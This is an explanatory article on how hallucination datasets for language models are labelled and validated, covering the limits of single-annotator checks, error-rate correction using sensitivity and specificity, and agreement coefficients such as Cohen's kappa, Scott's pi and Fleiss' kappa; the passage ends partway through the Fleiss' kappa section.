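# Inter-annotator agreement in hallucination labelling and the limits of validation by a single annotator

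## How hallucination datasets are labelled and checked

A hallucination dataset is a collection of texts written by language models, with labels showing which texts, or which parts of them, are false or unsupported. Researchers use these datasets to count how often a model hallucinates and to test detectors (systems that predict whether a text contains a hallucination) by comparing their predictions with the labels. In both cases researchers treat the labels as correct, so they call them reference labels or gold labels.

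Reference labels come from people, called annotators, who label each item using written guidelines, or from software whose output annotators have checked. Annotators make mistakes, get tired and interpret the same guidelines differently, so dataset builders often have two or more people label the same items separately and report how closely their labels match. This figure, called inter-annotator agreement, means little unless the reader knows what the annotators were judging and how many of them judged each item.

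### Two standards under one word

The term "hallucination" entered language research through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Summarisation researchers then adopted it in a slightly different sense. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span (a stretch of words) that the source document does not support. As language models improved, researchers also began using the word for fluent statements that are false.

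A text can be judged by two standards. It is faithful if the accompanying source or reference supports its content, and factually correct if it is true of the world, regardless of the source. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of machine-written summaries with human labels, gives the hypothetical example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary containing the words "water is odorless" would be true but unfaithful, while one repeating that water has a smell would be faithful but false.

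A statement can be true even if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, one model summarised a BBC article about a candidate for mayor of London and correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which the article did not mention. Researchers call an addition of this kind an extrinsic hallucination, and a distortion of material in the source an intrinsic one. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in that study were false, so an annotator who confused truth with support from the source would seldom have given them a different label.

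The gap between faithfulness and factual correctness is far wider with the short reference answers common in question answering. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define both standards in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if the reference fails to support at least one claim in it. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable detail that is false. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris", the answers "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887" are hallucinated under both standards. A correct answer with a true extra detail is hallucinated only under faithfulness, because the one-word reference doesn't support that detail.

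Their experiment shows how much the labels depend on the instructions. They used GPT-5.4 as an LLM judge, a language model that labels text in place of a person, on 300 answers from the model Mistral-7B. A human annotator who checked for factual correctness had passed 147 of these. The judge flagged 144 of the 147 when told to flag anything the reference did not support. It flagged 40 when told to flag only contradictions and false details, but then also missed 17 answers that the annotator had marked as hallucinated.

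Liu and colleagues propose that every dataset declare its "world", meaning the facts that count as true and a rule for which source wins when two conflict. In their example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call the answer a hallucination and someone who works on general question answering might not, without either being mistaken about Holmes. Many studies do not specify which facts count as true. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Comparison with the input text was by far the most common standard. Only seven papers checked against outside knowledge, and in 11 the surveyors could not tell what the annotators had checked against.

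### What an annotator can mark

An annotator can judge a whole answer or only part of it. For example, *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers, includes a question about which sura, or chapter, of the Qur'an has two places of prostration. The model answered Surat al-Hajj, verses 18 and 29. The sura and verse 18 are right, but the second place is verse 77.

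| Unit | What the annotator decides | Result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Is anything in it hallucinated? | Yes |
| Sentence | Is anything in this sentence hallucinated? | Yes, for the only sentence |
| Claim | Is this single statement true? | The sura is al-Hajj: true. One place is verse 18: true. The other is verse 29: false |
| Span | Which characters are wrong? | "29" |

Whole-answer labels are quick to make, but they give this answer, with its single wrong number, the same label as one that is entirely wrong. Sentence labels, which annotators gave to image captions for *HalDec-Bench* (2025), help locate errors in longer texts. If the model had added a second, correct sentence about al-Hajj, only the first would be labelled as hallucinated.

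Somebody has to split the text into claims before anyone can judge them, a step that a reader of the dataset may not notice. Liu and colleagues treat how to do this as a design decision for whoever builds the evaluation. A careless split changes the meaning, for example by turning "X is likely true" into "X is true".

Annotators who mark spans need a rule for where an error begins and ends. Bekhouche and colleagues told annotators to mark minimal but complete spans, with enough text to identify the error and no correct material around it. Two separate errors get two spans, and an answer that is nonsense throughout gets one long span. The annotators marked 2,419 spans in 1,789 hallucinated answers. The median span was six words long, and 197 spans were a single word.

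A simple rule can convert fine labels into coarse ones. Bao and colleagues had annotators label spans as unwanted, benign (unsupported, but true or reasonable enough that a reader would accept it) or questionable, then gave each summary the worst label among its spans. Coarse labels can't be converted back into fine ones, because they don't record which words led to the label.

### Where the labels come from

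The most direct method is to collect what models write and have people mark the errors. Maynez and colleagues took 500 news articles, each with four machine summaries and one by a journalist, and had three annotators read all 2,500 article-summary pairs. Such data contains errors that models actually made, but they are hard to find because nobody knows beforehand where they are or whether there are any. Bao and colleagues chose passages with summaries on which existing automatic detectors disagreed, so the hallucination rates they report apply to hard cases and not to summaries in general.

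Other builders insert the errors themselves. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), which covers several languages, edited model outputs to introduce hallucinations. Two native speakers of each language then compared the original with the edited version without seeing the intended label. In *HAD* (2025), two annotators checked each inserted hallucination against the definition of its type and a list of further criteria, and only 66.37% of the raw items passed. The researchers repaired failed items where they could and then added an equal number of clean texts. The prevalence of hallucination (the share of items that contain one) in the finished test set is therefore exactly half. The builders chose this proportion, so it does not measure how often models err.

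Automatic labels are the cheapest to produce. Valjakka and colleagues list several detector studies that counted an answer as correct when its word overlap with the reference, measured by ROUGE-L, passed a threshold of 0.3 in one study and 0.5 in others. Newer work tends to use an LLM judge, with people checking part of its output. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports a different check, in which the researchers replaced the labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Claude Opus 4. One detector's score barely changed, from 0.910 to 0.923 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is some evidence that the choice between those two models matters little, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right, since two models from one company may well make the same mistakes.

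### Four checking designs

In the cheapest design, one annotator labels every item once, and that label becomes the item's reference label. Agreement cannot be measured because no item has two labels. This is easy to miss when there are several annotators. For *JointCQ* (2025), a system that extracts claims from answers and verifies them, three volunteers labelled a set of claims, but each claim went to only one of them. Of the 64 evaluations in the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues, 27 had no agreement figure. One of those 27 used a single annotator per example, and the papers for seven others did not mention the number of annotators.

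When labels already exist, often from an LLM judge, one person may check a validation sample, a subset meant to show the quality of the whole dataset. This gives the rate at which that person accepts the labels, but doesn't show whether a second person would have accepted the same ones. *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for errors in medical reasoning, used two evaluators with medical backgrounds to check a 10% sample. The judge matched the evaluators 94.0% of the time on whether an answer was correct. The evaluators matched each other 96.2% of the time, which provides a baseline for the judge's figure. Samples tend to be small because checking is slow, a limit that *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* acknowledges for its own sample.

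In a third design, a primary annotator labels everything and a second labels a subset without seeing the first set of labels. Valjakka and colleagues used this design, with the primary annotator labelling all 900 answers and the second labelling 300 of them. The annotators agreed on 271 of the 300 (90.3%), and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.808. Valjakka and colleagues used the second set of labels only to measure agreement and support quality control. They kept the primary annotator's labels as the reference for all 900 answers, including the 29 disputed ones, which they did not adjudicate.

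In the most expensive design, several annotators label every item, and a further review, called adjudication, decides the disputed ones. In *FaithBench*, two annotators read every batch of summaries and a third read most of them. They worked alone in the first round and discussed their differences in the second, where they were encouraged to keep their labels if they were confident. Some datasets use a vote instead of a discussion. For *PerHalluEval* (2025), a Persian benchmark, three annotators labelled each item, and items that at least two of them marked as hallucinated entered the final hallucination set.

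Real projects mix these designs. Bekhouche and colleagues had one expert for each of four subjects label 1,000 answers. Two research assistants then reviewed the finished records, but the expert who had written the original label settled any dispute.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if repeating the work gives the same result. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Klaus Krippendorff distinguishes three forms of reliability. Stability means that one annotator gives the same items the same labels when labelling them again later. Reproducibility, which he also calls replicability, means that different annotators choose the same labels when working separately from the same written instructions. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard.

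Stability is the weakest evidence, since an annotator can repeat the same mistake for years, but it is still worth having. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) lists tiredness, distraction, changed guidelines and learning on the job among the reasons labels drift during a project. A lone annotator could test for drift by relabelling some items after a few weeks, though according to *Consistency is Key* (2023) language researchers rarely, if ever, report such a test. Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but a trusted standard seldom exists, and if one existed for the whole dataset there would be no need to label it. The remaining option is reproducibility, which researchers usually measure by inter-annotator agreement.

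The measurement works only if the annotators are independent. Krippendorff warns that agreement is deceptively high when annotators are close acquaintances or settle doubts by consensus. In *FaithBench*, for example, agreement in the first round was sometimes as low as zero, and it rose significantly after the annotators talked. The discussion may well have improved the labels, since even experienced annotators had missed things alone. But the higher figure reflects what one group could agree on together, and a new group with the same guidelines might agree on different labels.

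Reliability is separate from validity, which is whether the labels capture what they are meant to capture. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that reliability has to come first because if annotators keep disagreeing, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material, and in neither case can a user trust the labels. But good agreement does not guarantee validity, because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, two annotators who compare answers only with the passage will both mark "water is odorless" as a hallucination. They agree perfectly, but their label is wrong if it is meant to record factual correctness. Similarly, two annotators who never look up when Paris was founded may both accept 1887 as the date.

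In the data from Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators labelled the same 300 answers and disagreed on 29. The labels are binary, so if each answer has one right label, exactly one annotator was wrong in each dispute, and at least 29 of their 600 labels were wrong. On each of the other 271 answers, the annotators were either both right or both wrong, and the agreement figure is the same in either case.

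## What a check by one annotator can and cannot show

Papers that introduce a dataset often report that one person checked a sample and found, for example, 95 of 100 labels correct. This shows only that the person agreed with 95 of the labels. They may have accepted some wrong labels and rejected some correct ones. The gap between the reported figure and the sample's true accuracy depends on how often the person makes each of these mistakes.

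### The error rate that a checker reports

A checker, as the word is used here, is an annotator who reviews labels that already exist. Let e be the true error rate, meaning the share of labels that are wrong. Let Se, the checker's sensitivity, be the share of wrong labels that the checker catches, and let Sp, the specificity, be the share of right labels that the checker passes. The checker rejects the wrong labels they catch plus the right labels they misjudge, so:

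reported error rate = e·Se + (1 − e)(1 − Sp)

Suppose 100 of a dataset's 1,000 labels are wrong, a true error rate of 10%, and the checker accepts 98% of the correct labels. The checker then wrongly rejects 18 of the 900 correct labels. If they also reject half of the wrong labels, that adds 50 rejections, and the reported error rate is 6.8%. If they reject only a fifth of the wrong labels, that adds 20, and the reported rate is 3.8%.

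A sensitivity of 50% is plausible. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what short texts reveal about their speakers, the routine annotators often found only about half of the cases that an expert later confirmed, though the expert reviewed only items with disputed labels.

The reported rate can also be too high, and it depends more on the checker's specificity when fewer labels are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, a checker with 50% sensitivity and 98% specificity catches five of them and rejects about 20 correct ones. The reported rate is then 2.5% instead of 1%, and four out of five rejections are the checker's mistakes.

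Anyone who knows Se and Sp can work backwards to the true rate:

e = (reported error rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For a reported 6.8%, with Se at 50% and Sp at 98%, this correction gives 0.048 / 0.48, or 10%. Epidemiologists have used it since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. In one of its examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, so a model that got every question wrong would still score 30%.

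The correction needs values for Se and Sp. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to run the judge on a calibration set of items whose true labels are known and count its mistakes. People can supply those labels for an LLM judge, but when the checker is the most trusted person on the project, nobody can supply more trusted labels to compare with theirs.

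Without a calibration set there is one observed number and three unknowns. Every row in this table produces a reported error rate of 3.8%:

| True error rate | Wrong labels caught (Se) | Right labels passed (Sp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 98% |
| 3.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 98% |
| 20% | 11% | 98% |

Checking more items would make the 3.8% more precise, but it would not help anyone choose between the rows. If a checker's rejections are unrelated to whether the labels are correct, Se and Sp add up to 100% and the correction fails because it divides by zero. For example, someone who rejects 5% of labels without reading them will report an error rate of 5% for any dataset.

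Two checks of TACRED, a dataset of sentences labelled with the relation between two people, places or organisations, produced very different error rates. Klie and colleagues report that the dataset's builders inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7% of labels were wrong. Another team later inspected every item and put the figure at 23.9%. If the 300 items were a random sample, chance cannot explain the difference, because at a true rate of 23.9% the builders should have found around 72 errors, and they found about 20. Either they missed most of the errors or the two teams disagreed about what counts as one. If the later figure is right and the builders never marked a correct label as wrong, they caught 28% of the errors in their sample.

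### What a second and a third annotator add

With two annotators, each item has four possible outcomes: both reject the label, only one or only the other does, or neither does. The four shares must add up to 100%, so they supply three independent numbers. The unknowns are the true error rate and each annotator's Se and Sp, which makes five. Each outcome has its own equation. For example, the share of labels that both annotators reject is:

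e·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − e)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

Multiplying the rates assumes that the annotators' errors are independent given the truth. If a label is wrong, one annotator must be equally likely to miss it whether or not the other does.

Speybroeck, Praet and colleagues (2011), in *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence*, count equations and unknowns for blood tests when none of the tests is good enough to serve as the standard. The count is the same for annotators:

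| Annotators per item | Independent observed frequencies | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |

Three annotators are therefore the smallest group whose labels can yield an estimate of the true error rate with no outside information. With fewer, researchers have to assume values for some of the unknowns. Speybroeck and colleagues asked four experts for plausible ranges, and the experts put the sensitivity of microscopy at 70% to 100%. The Vietnamese data did not fit this range, so the researchers had to widen it to 40% to 100%. A dataset builder who assumes that an expert catches at least 70% of errors could be wrong in the same way.

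A simulation by McDonald and Hodgson (2018), in *Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence*, shows how badly one imperfect observer can mislead and what three can achieve together. The observers were three tests, based on those used for tuberculosis in badgers, applied to 875 simulated animals, 24% of them infected. Taken at face value, the tests put the infection rate at 17.0%, 24.2% and 2.5%. The second test came close to the true rate only because its false positives happened to offset the infected animals it missed, about a fifth of the total infected. Combining all three tests with good prior information about each gave an estimate of 24.8%, with a range of 19.4% to 30.8%. With only vague prior information, the estimate was 20.9%, with a range of 12.9% to 31.1%.

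With seven equations for seven unknowns, there are no spare equations, and the calculation can go wrong. In the simulation with vague prior information, the fitting procedure sometimes settled on different answers depending on where it started. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* explains that there are also usually two solutions that fit equally well, each the mirror image of the other. For a labelling project, one solution might be that 10% of labels are wrong and the annotators are mostly good at spotting them, and the other that 90% are wrong and the annotators mostly reject the right ones. Common sense favours the first, but the two can't be distinguished from the labels alone.

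Independence is the harder condition to meet. Annotators on one project work from the same guidelines, often learn the task from the same person, and find the same items difficult. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested the effect of assuming that four tests err independently when two of them tend to miss the same cases. Across 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each, the analysis tended to overestimate the sensitivity of the two linked tests, by a median of 9 percentage points, and to underestimate how common the disease was. In labelling, the same assumption would overestimate how many hallucinations annotators with a shared blind spot catch, and underestimate how common hallucinations are in the dataset.

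The standard checks for this problem did poorly. One widely used plot indicated the linked pair in only 12.1% of cases and an unlinked pair in 64.9%. Adding annotators is therefore not enough, and they also need to differ enough from one another to make different mistakes.

### Checking twice and checking blind

When a single annotator relabels items to test stability, the second pass catches slips. For example, an item marked "supported" in March and "unsupported" in April needs to be rechecked. The second pass cannot measure reproducibility, because the annotator brings the same knowledge and reading of the guidelines to both passes.

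*MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in its guidelines for checkers. A trial of 200 patients finds that Drug A cut hospital readmissions by 30%, and a statement labelled as true extends the result to "all patients". Under the guidelines, checkers should reject the label because the trial did not cover all patients. A checker who considers this a harmless simplification will accept the label in both a first and a repeat check, making the same error twice while agreeing perfectly with themselves.

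A second pass by the same annotator does not provide enough information to estimate sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp). If Se and Sp stay the same between passes, items rejected only the first time should be as common as items rejected only the second time, so the two passes give only two independent numbers for three unknowns (Se, Sp and prevalence). The errors in the two passes are also not independent, since one person made them all.

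It also matters whether the checker can see the label under review. Asking "Is this label right?" is quicker than asking "What label would you give?", but it encourages the checker to agree. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a study of image labelling, reports that annotators who see a proposed class tend to accept it too readily. When annotators had to choose the class themselves, without a proposal, the task took about twice as long, which the researchers considered very costly at scale.

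Text labels are open to the same influence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), suggestions from a language model swayed crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task. The study leaves open whether specialists would be swayed less. *ROBoto2* (2025), a system for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, let experts change anything in the model's output. Its developers can count the changes, but they acknowledge that seeing the output may have influenced the experts.

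A checker who leans towards accepting labels reports a lower error rate, because they catch fewer wrong labels and raise fewer false alarms. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and a checker working blind has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. If showing the checker the labels changes these to 40% and 99%, the reported error rate falls from 6.8% to 4.9%, even though the labels are the same. When two checkers both see the label, it can also lead them to the same answer, which raises their agreement and violates the independence that any correction requires.

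Showing labels at some point can be useful, because a second opinion draws attention to things a reader overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt*, the language model picked up cases that the annotators had missed. For example, it marked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. The project showed the model's labels only after annotators had recorded their own, which kept their judgments independent and still let a reviewer compare the two.

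### MedHal and M4FC

MedHal is a set of 828,974 medical statements, each labelled as factual or not. Lamarche and colleagues built most of it by having a language model rewrite material from existing medical datasets. To check the labels, two of the co-authors, both PhD students in the medical field, reviewed the same 400 statements, 100 from each of four tasks. Half were labelled factual and half not. The reviewers could see each statement's label and recorded whether they agreed with it.

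One annotator judged 86.3% of the labels valid and the other 96.3%. They gave the same verdict on 86% of the items, and their AC1, a chance-corrected coefficient meant for data in which nearly all answers fall into one category, was 0.83. Lamarche and colleagues describe this as high agreement and consider the dataset good enough for meaningful evaluation. The published percentages imply roughly the following counts:

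| | Lenient annotator passed | Lenient annotator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator passed | 337 | 8 |
| Strict annotator rejected | 48 | 7 |

The paper would have reported an error rate of 13.8% if the strict annotator had worked alone, and 3.8% if the lenient one had. Adjusting for each of the four tasks' share of the full dataset gives roughly 14% and 4%. Across 828,974 statements, that means more than 110,000 wrong labels by the strict annotator's standard and fewer than 40,000 by the lenient one's. A reader who saw only one of these results would have had no reason to suspect that the other was possible.

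The 86% agreement comes almost entirely from labels that both annotators accepted. Both rejected only about seven of the 63 labels that at least one of them rejected. The strict annotator accepted about eight of the 15 labels that the lenient one rejected, so the strict annotator was not simply finding everything the lenient one found and more.

The annotators disagreed mostly about statements that were not specific enough. Some were true at one point in a patient's treatment and false at another, and some were true in a narrow context but false as a general claim. The annotators differed most on 100 items whose labels came unchanged from an older dataset, MedNLI. One rejected 19 of these labels and the other rejected three. Both accepted all 100 labels on summaries, which could mean that every label was correct or that both annotators relied on the labels they were shown.

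An annotator who finds more errors has not necessarily read more carefully. In the formula, a high rejection rate can come from either high sensitivity or low specificity, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which. A dataset from a neighbouring field shows that the strict reading can be wrong.

For *M4FC*, Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych (2025) collected 4,982 images that professional fact-checkers had investigated. They used GPT-4o to read the fact-checkers' articles and extract labels such as who made a claim, where a photograph was taken and whether the claim was false. Two crowdworkers then read each article in a sample and marked every extracted label as correct or wrong. The researchers excluded 33 of the 79 participants for failing more than five of the 15 attention checks.

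The error rate is 11.0% if a label counts as incorrect when either crowdworker objected, and 0.9% if both had to object. Because agreement was low for some types of label, the researchers themselves checked all the labels in the test set against the articles and found that only 0.7% were fully or partly wrong. They concluded that the crowdworkers had overstated the errors. In one case, both crowdworkers rejected a correct label for an image of a protest in Dhaka that people had shared as one in Kerala. The researchers think the crowdworkers confused the claimed event with the real one.

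A single crowdworker objected to about 6% of the labels on average, the midpoint of 11.0% and 0.9%. If the true error rate in the sample was also 0.7%, a checker who wrongly rejects one correct label in 19 would be enough to produce that figure. This is the clean-dataset problem from the earlier arithmetic. It arose even though the crowdworkers could see the proposed labels, so showing people a label doesn't always make them accept it.

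The 0.7% figure also has weaknesses, because it comes from the researchers who built the dataset. They knew which labels GPT-4o had proposed, and like any annotators they can miss wrong labels and reject correct ones. Their figure is still more believable than the crowdworkers' because they knew the task well and the disputed cases they describe are convincing. For MedHal, no comparable review of the disputed items settles which annotator was closer to the truth. The error rate could be near 2% if only the rejections shared by both annotators are right, near 16% if every rejection by either annotator is right, and higher still if both missed the same errors.

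### How often readers are left without a second opinion

The survey by Schmidtová and colleagues includes 27 evaluations without an agreement figure. Up to eight of these may have relied on a single annotator. The other 19 apparently had more than one, but without an agreement figure, readers know no more about their reproducibility than if one person had done the work.

Reported agreement figures may be higher than is typical. Schmidtová and colleagues rated agreement as high in 20 evaluations, medium in 15 and low in two, and they suspect that researchers with poor agreement often chose not to report it. Only 22 of the 64 evaluations described any measures to ensure annotation quality, such as a pilot study or training.

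The checker's own mistakes matter at the error rates that are typically published. Klie and colleagues found a median error rate of 6% among the text datasets that reported one. A checker who catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct labels would report 6% when about 8% of the labels are wrong. With the same rate of wrong flags, a checker who catches only a fifth of the errors would report 6% when about 22% of the labels are wrong.

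### The case for a single expert

Both surveys relied on the practice they examine. For the survey of hallucination studies, each paper went to one author, who extracted the details. Two authors later reconfirmed all the entries, but the team did not measure agreement because reading the papers took so much time. For the survey of dataset papers, the first author alone coded 591 publications.

Klie and colleagues defend their use of a single annotator. The coding scheme was intricate and changed as the work went on, the job required an experienced researcher, and annotation alone took over 100 hours. Instead of adding a second annotator, they used a second round to apply the finished scheme consistently and then a validation round with some automatic checks. They call the arrangement "not ideal" but point out that earlier surveys in the field had worked in a similar way.

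The most obvious argument for using a single annotator is cost. Labelling every item twice can use up money that would otherwise pay for twice as many items, and it may be hard to find even one expert in medicine or law. Skill matters as much, because two people who don't understand the material can't replace one who does. In M4FC, two crowdworkers per item judged the labels less accurately than the researchers did in their own review. Geng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the difficulty of the task, since the remaining crowdworkers had all passed the attention checks.

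A single annotator also applies one interpretation throughout, which helps with comparisons. The formula also applies when the annotator marks hallucinated answers instead of wrong labels. If one person judges two models with the same Se and Sp, the gap between the reported hallucination rates is the true gap multiplied by (Se + Sp − 1). With a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%, true rates of 20% and 10% are reported as 11.6% and 6.8%. Both figures are too low and the gap has shrunk by about half, but the better model still has the lower rate. McDonald and Hodgson likewise consider uncorrected test results useful for comparing populations, even when the absolute rates are wrong.

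The comparison holds only if the annotator is equally good at catching both models' errors. Suppose the model with the 20% rate makes subtle mistakes and the annotator catches a fifth of them, while the other model makes obvious mistakes and the annotator catches 90%. The reported rates are then 5.6% and 10.8%, so the worse model appears better.

These arguments support having one expert label most of a dataset, but they are a much weaker reason to have no second annotator at all, because labelling a small overlap subset takes far less work than labelling everything twice. For the survey of dataset papers, having a second researcher code a tenth of the material would have added about ten hours to the hundred, plus training time. Valjakka and colleagues had a second annotator label a third of the answers. In that design, the expert's interpretation still determines the labels, and readers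 can see how often another person working from the same guidelines would have decided differently.

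## How agreement is calculated: Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Once two annotators have labelled the same items, the simplest summary is percent agreement, the share of those items on which their labels match. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 answers and decide whether each one is hallucinated:

| | Second annotator: hallucinated | Second annotator: not hallucinated | Total |
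|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: hallucinated | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| First annotator: not hallucinated | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on the 30 answers that both marked and the 55 that neither marked, so percent agreement is 85%.

### Why percent agreement is too generous

Annotators would agree on some answers by chance. Two people who chose between two labels by tossing coins would agree on about half of the answers. With three equally likely labels they would agree on about a third, as Artstein and Poesio point out, so percent agreement tends to be higher when the guidelines offer fewer labels.

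Chance agreement also rises when annotators use one label more than the others. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, discusses a panel whose members rated cases "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Pairs agreed between 60% and 82.5% of the time. If two members had each chosen "appropriate" at random 80% of the time, they would have agreed on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), more than the lowest pair's 60%. Without knowing how often the panel chose "appropriate", a reader cannot tell whether 60% or even 70% agreement is better than chance.

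An early correction from 1954, called S, assumes that every label is equally likely by chance. For the 100 answers, it subtracts chance agreement of 50% from both the observed agreement and the maximum, giving (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.70. Artstein and Poesio object that anyone can raise S by adding labels that nobody uses. If the guidelines had also offered "cannot tell" and neither annotator had chosen it, chance agreement would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 and S would rise to 0.775. The coefficients in common use avoid this by estimating chance agreement from the labels the annotators gave.

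### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two annotators and unordered categories. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the many extensions that followed. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label rates to calculate the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the first annotator marked 40% of the answers and the second marked 35%. If their labels were unrelated, both would mark an answer 0.40 × 0.35 = 14% of the time, and neither would mark it 0.60 × 0.65 = 39% of the time. Expected agreement is the sum, 53%.

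If the second annotator's 35 "hallucinated" and 65 "not hallucinated" labels were randomly reassigned among the 100 answers, while the first annotator's labels stayed in place, the two sets of labels would still match on 53 answers on average.

The most that two annotators can achieve is 100 matches, so there are 47 to gain beyond chance. These two gained 32 of them, and kappa is the ratio. With Po for observed agreement and Pe for expected agreement:

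kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.68

Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree on everything and 0 when they agree as often as they would if their labels were shuffled at random. It is negative when they agree less often than that, for example because one of them misread the form and swapped the two labels.

The formula can also be written in terms of disagreements, as 1 − (1 − Po) / (1 − Pe). The annotators disagreed on 15 answers, and shuffled labels would disagree on 47, so a kappa of 0.68 means that the annotators had 68% fewer disagreements than chance would produce. It does not mean that they agreed on 68% of the answers or that 68% of the labels are right. The correction for chance only sets the zero point of the scale and does not imply that anyone guessed.

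Readers can recover chance agreement from a published kappa, the number of disagreements and the sample size. In Valjakka and colleagues' overlap subset of 300 answers, the annotators disagreed on 29 and Cohen's kappa was 0.808. Dividing 29 by 0.192 (1 minus kappa) gives about 151 expected disagreements out of 300, so chance agreement was just under 50%.

### Scott's pi and the difference between two annotators

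William Scott proposed a similar coefficient, pi, in 1955. It uses the same formula but pools the two annotators' labels before estimating chance agreement. In the example, the annotators together gave 75 "hallucinated" labels out of 200, a pooled rate of 37.5%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.375² + 0.625², or 0.531, and pi is 0.680, compared with 0.681 for Cohen's kappa.

The two coefficients separate when one annotator marks far more than the other. Here are two more sets of 100 answers, each with 60% agreement and a pooled rate of 40%:

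| | Both marked | Only first | Only second | Neither | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes split evenly | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disputes all one way | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

In the second row, the first annotator marked 60 answers and the second marked 20. At these rates, they would match by chance 44% of the time, compared with 52% in the first row. Cohen's formula therefore subtracts less, so kappa is higher even though the number of disputes is the same.

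Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue that Cohen's kappa is seriously flawed because it lets systematic disagreement inflate the score and penalises annotators for using the labels equally often. If one annotator regularly marks more hallucinations than another, the labels depend on who did the work, and a test of reliability should detect that.

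Artstein and Poesio find the second charge unwarranted, because observed and expected agreement come from the same labels and do not vary independently. In their view, pi estimates how well arbitrary annotators would agree, while Cohen's kappa describes the particular two who did the labelling. They give the example of two stock analysts, one who usually recommends buying and one who usually recommends selling. The two will seldom agree, so their advice is not very reproducible, but when they do agree, their recommendation deserves more trust than the same advice from two like-minded analysts.

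When a second annotator relabels a subset of the data to test how reproducible the first annotator's labels are, Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or a similar coefficient. They argue convincingly that a stricter second annotator would have produced a different dataset, so the difference in strictness should count as disagreement.

The choice of coefficient seldom changes the result much when agreement is high. The labels from Valjakka and colleagues are a good test because the same annotator marked a hallucination in most of the disputes. With yes/no labels, chance agreement in Cohen's formula falls below 50% only if one annotator marks more than half of the items and the other marks fewer than half. For kappa to reach 0.808 with 29 disputes, one annotator must have marked a hallucination in at least 25 of them. Even so, Scott's pi for these labels would be 0.806 or 0.807, because 29 disputes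 among 300 answers can't make the annotators' overall rates of marking hallucinations very different.

### Fleiss' kappa

Three or more annotators can partly agree on an item, as when two pass an answer and the third marks it as hallucinated. Joseph Fleiss dealt with this in 1971 by comparing annotators in pairs. Three annotators form three pairs, and an item's agreement is the share of pairs whose labels match.

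Suppose three annotators label ten answers, and a vote means a "hallucinated" label:

| Votes for "hallucinated" | Number of answers | Matching pairs out of three | Agreement per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

For an item with c annotators, of whom n₁ chose the first label, n₂ the second and so on, the general formula is:

item agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [c(c − 1)]

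For an answer with one vote for "hallucinated" and two against, agreement is (0 + 2) / 6 = 1/3. The mean over the ten answers is (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.867.

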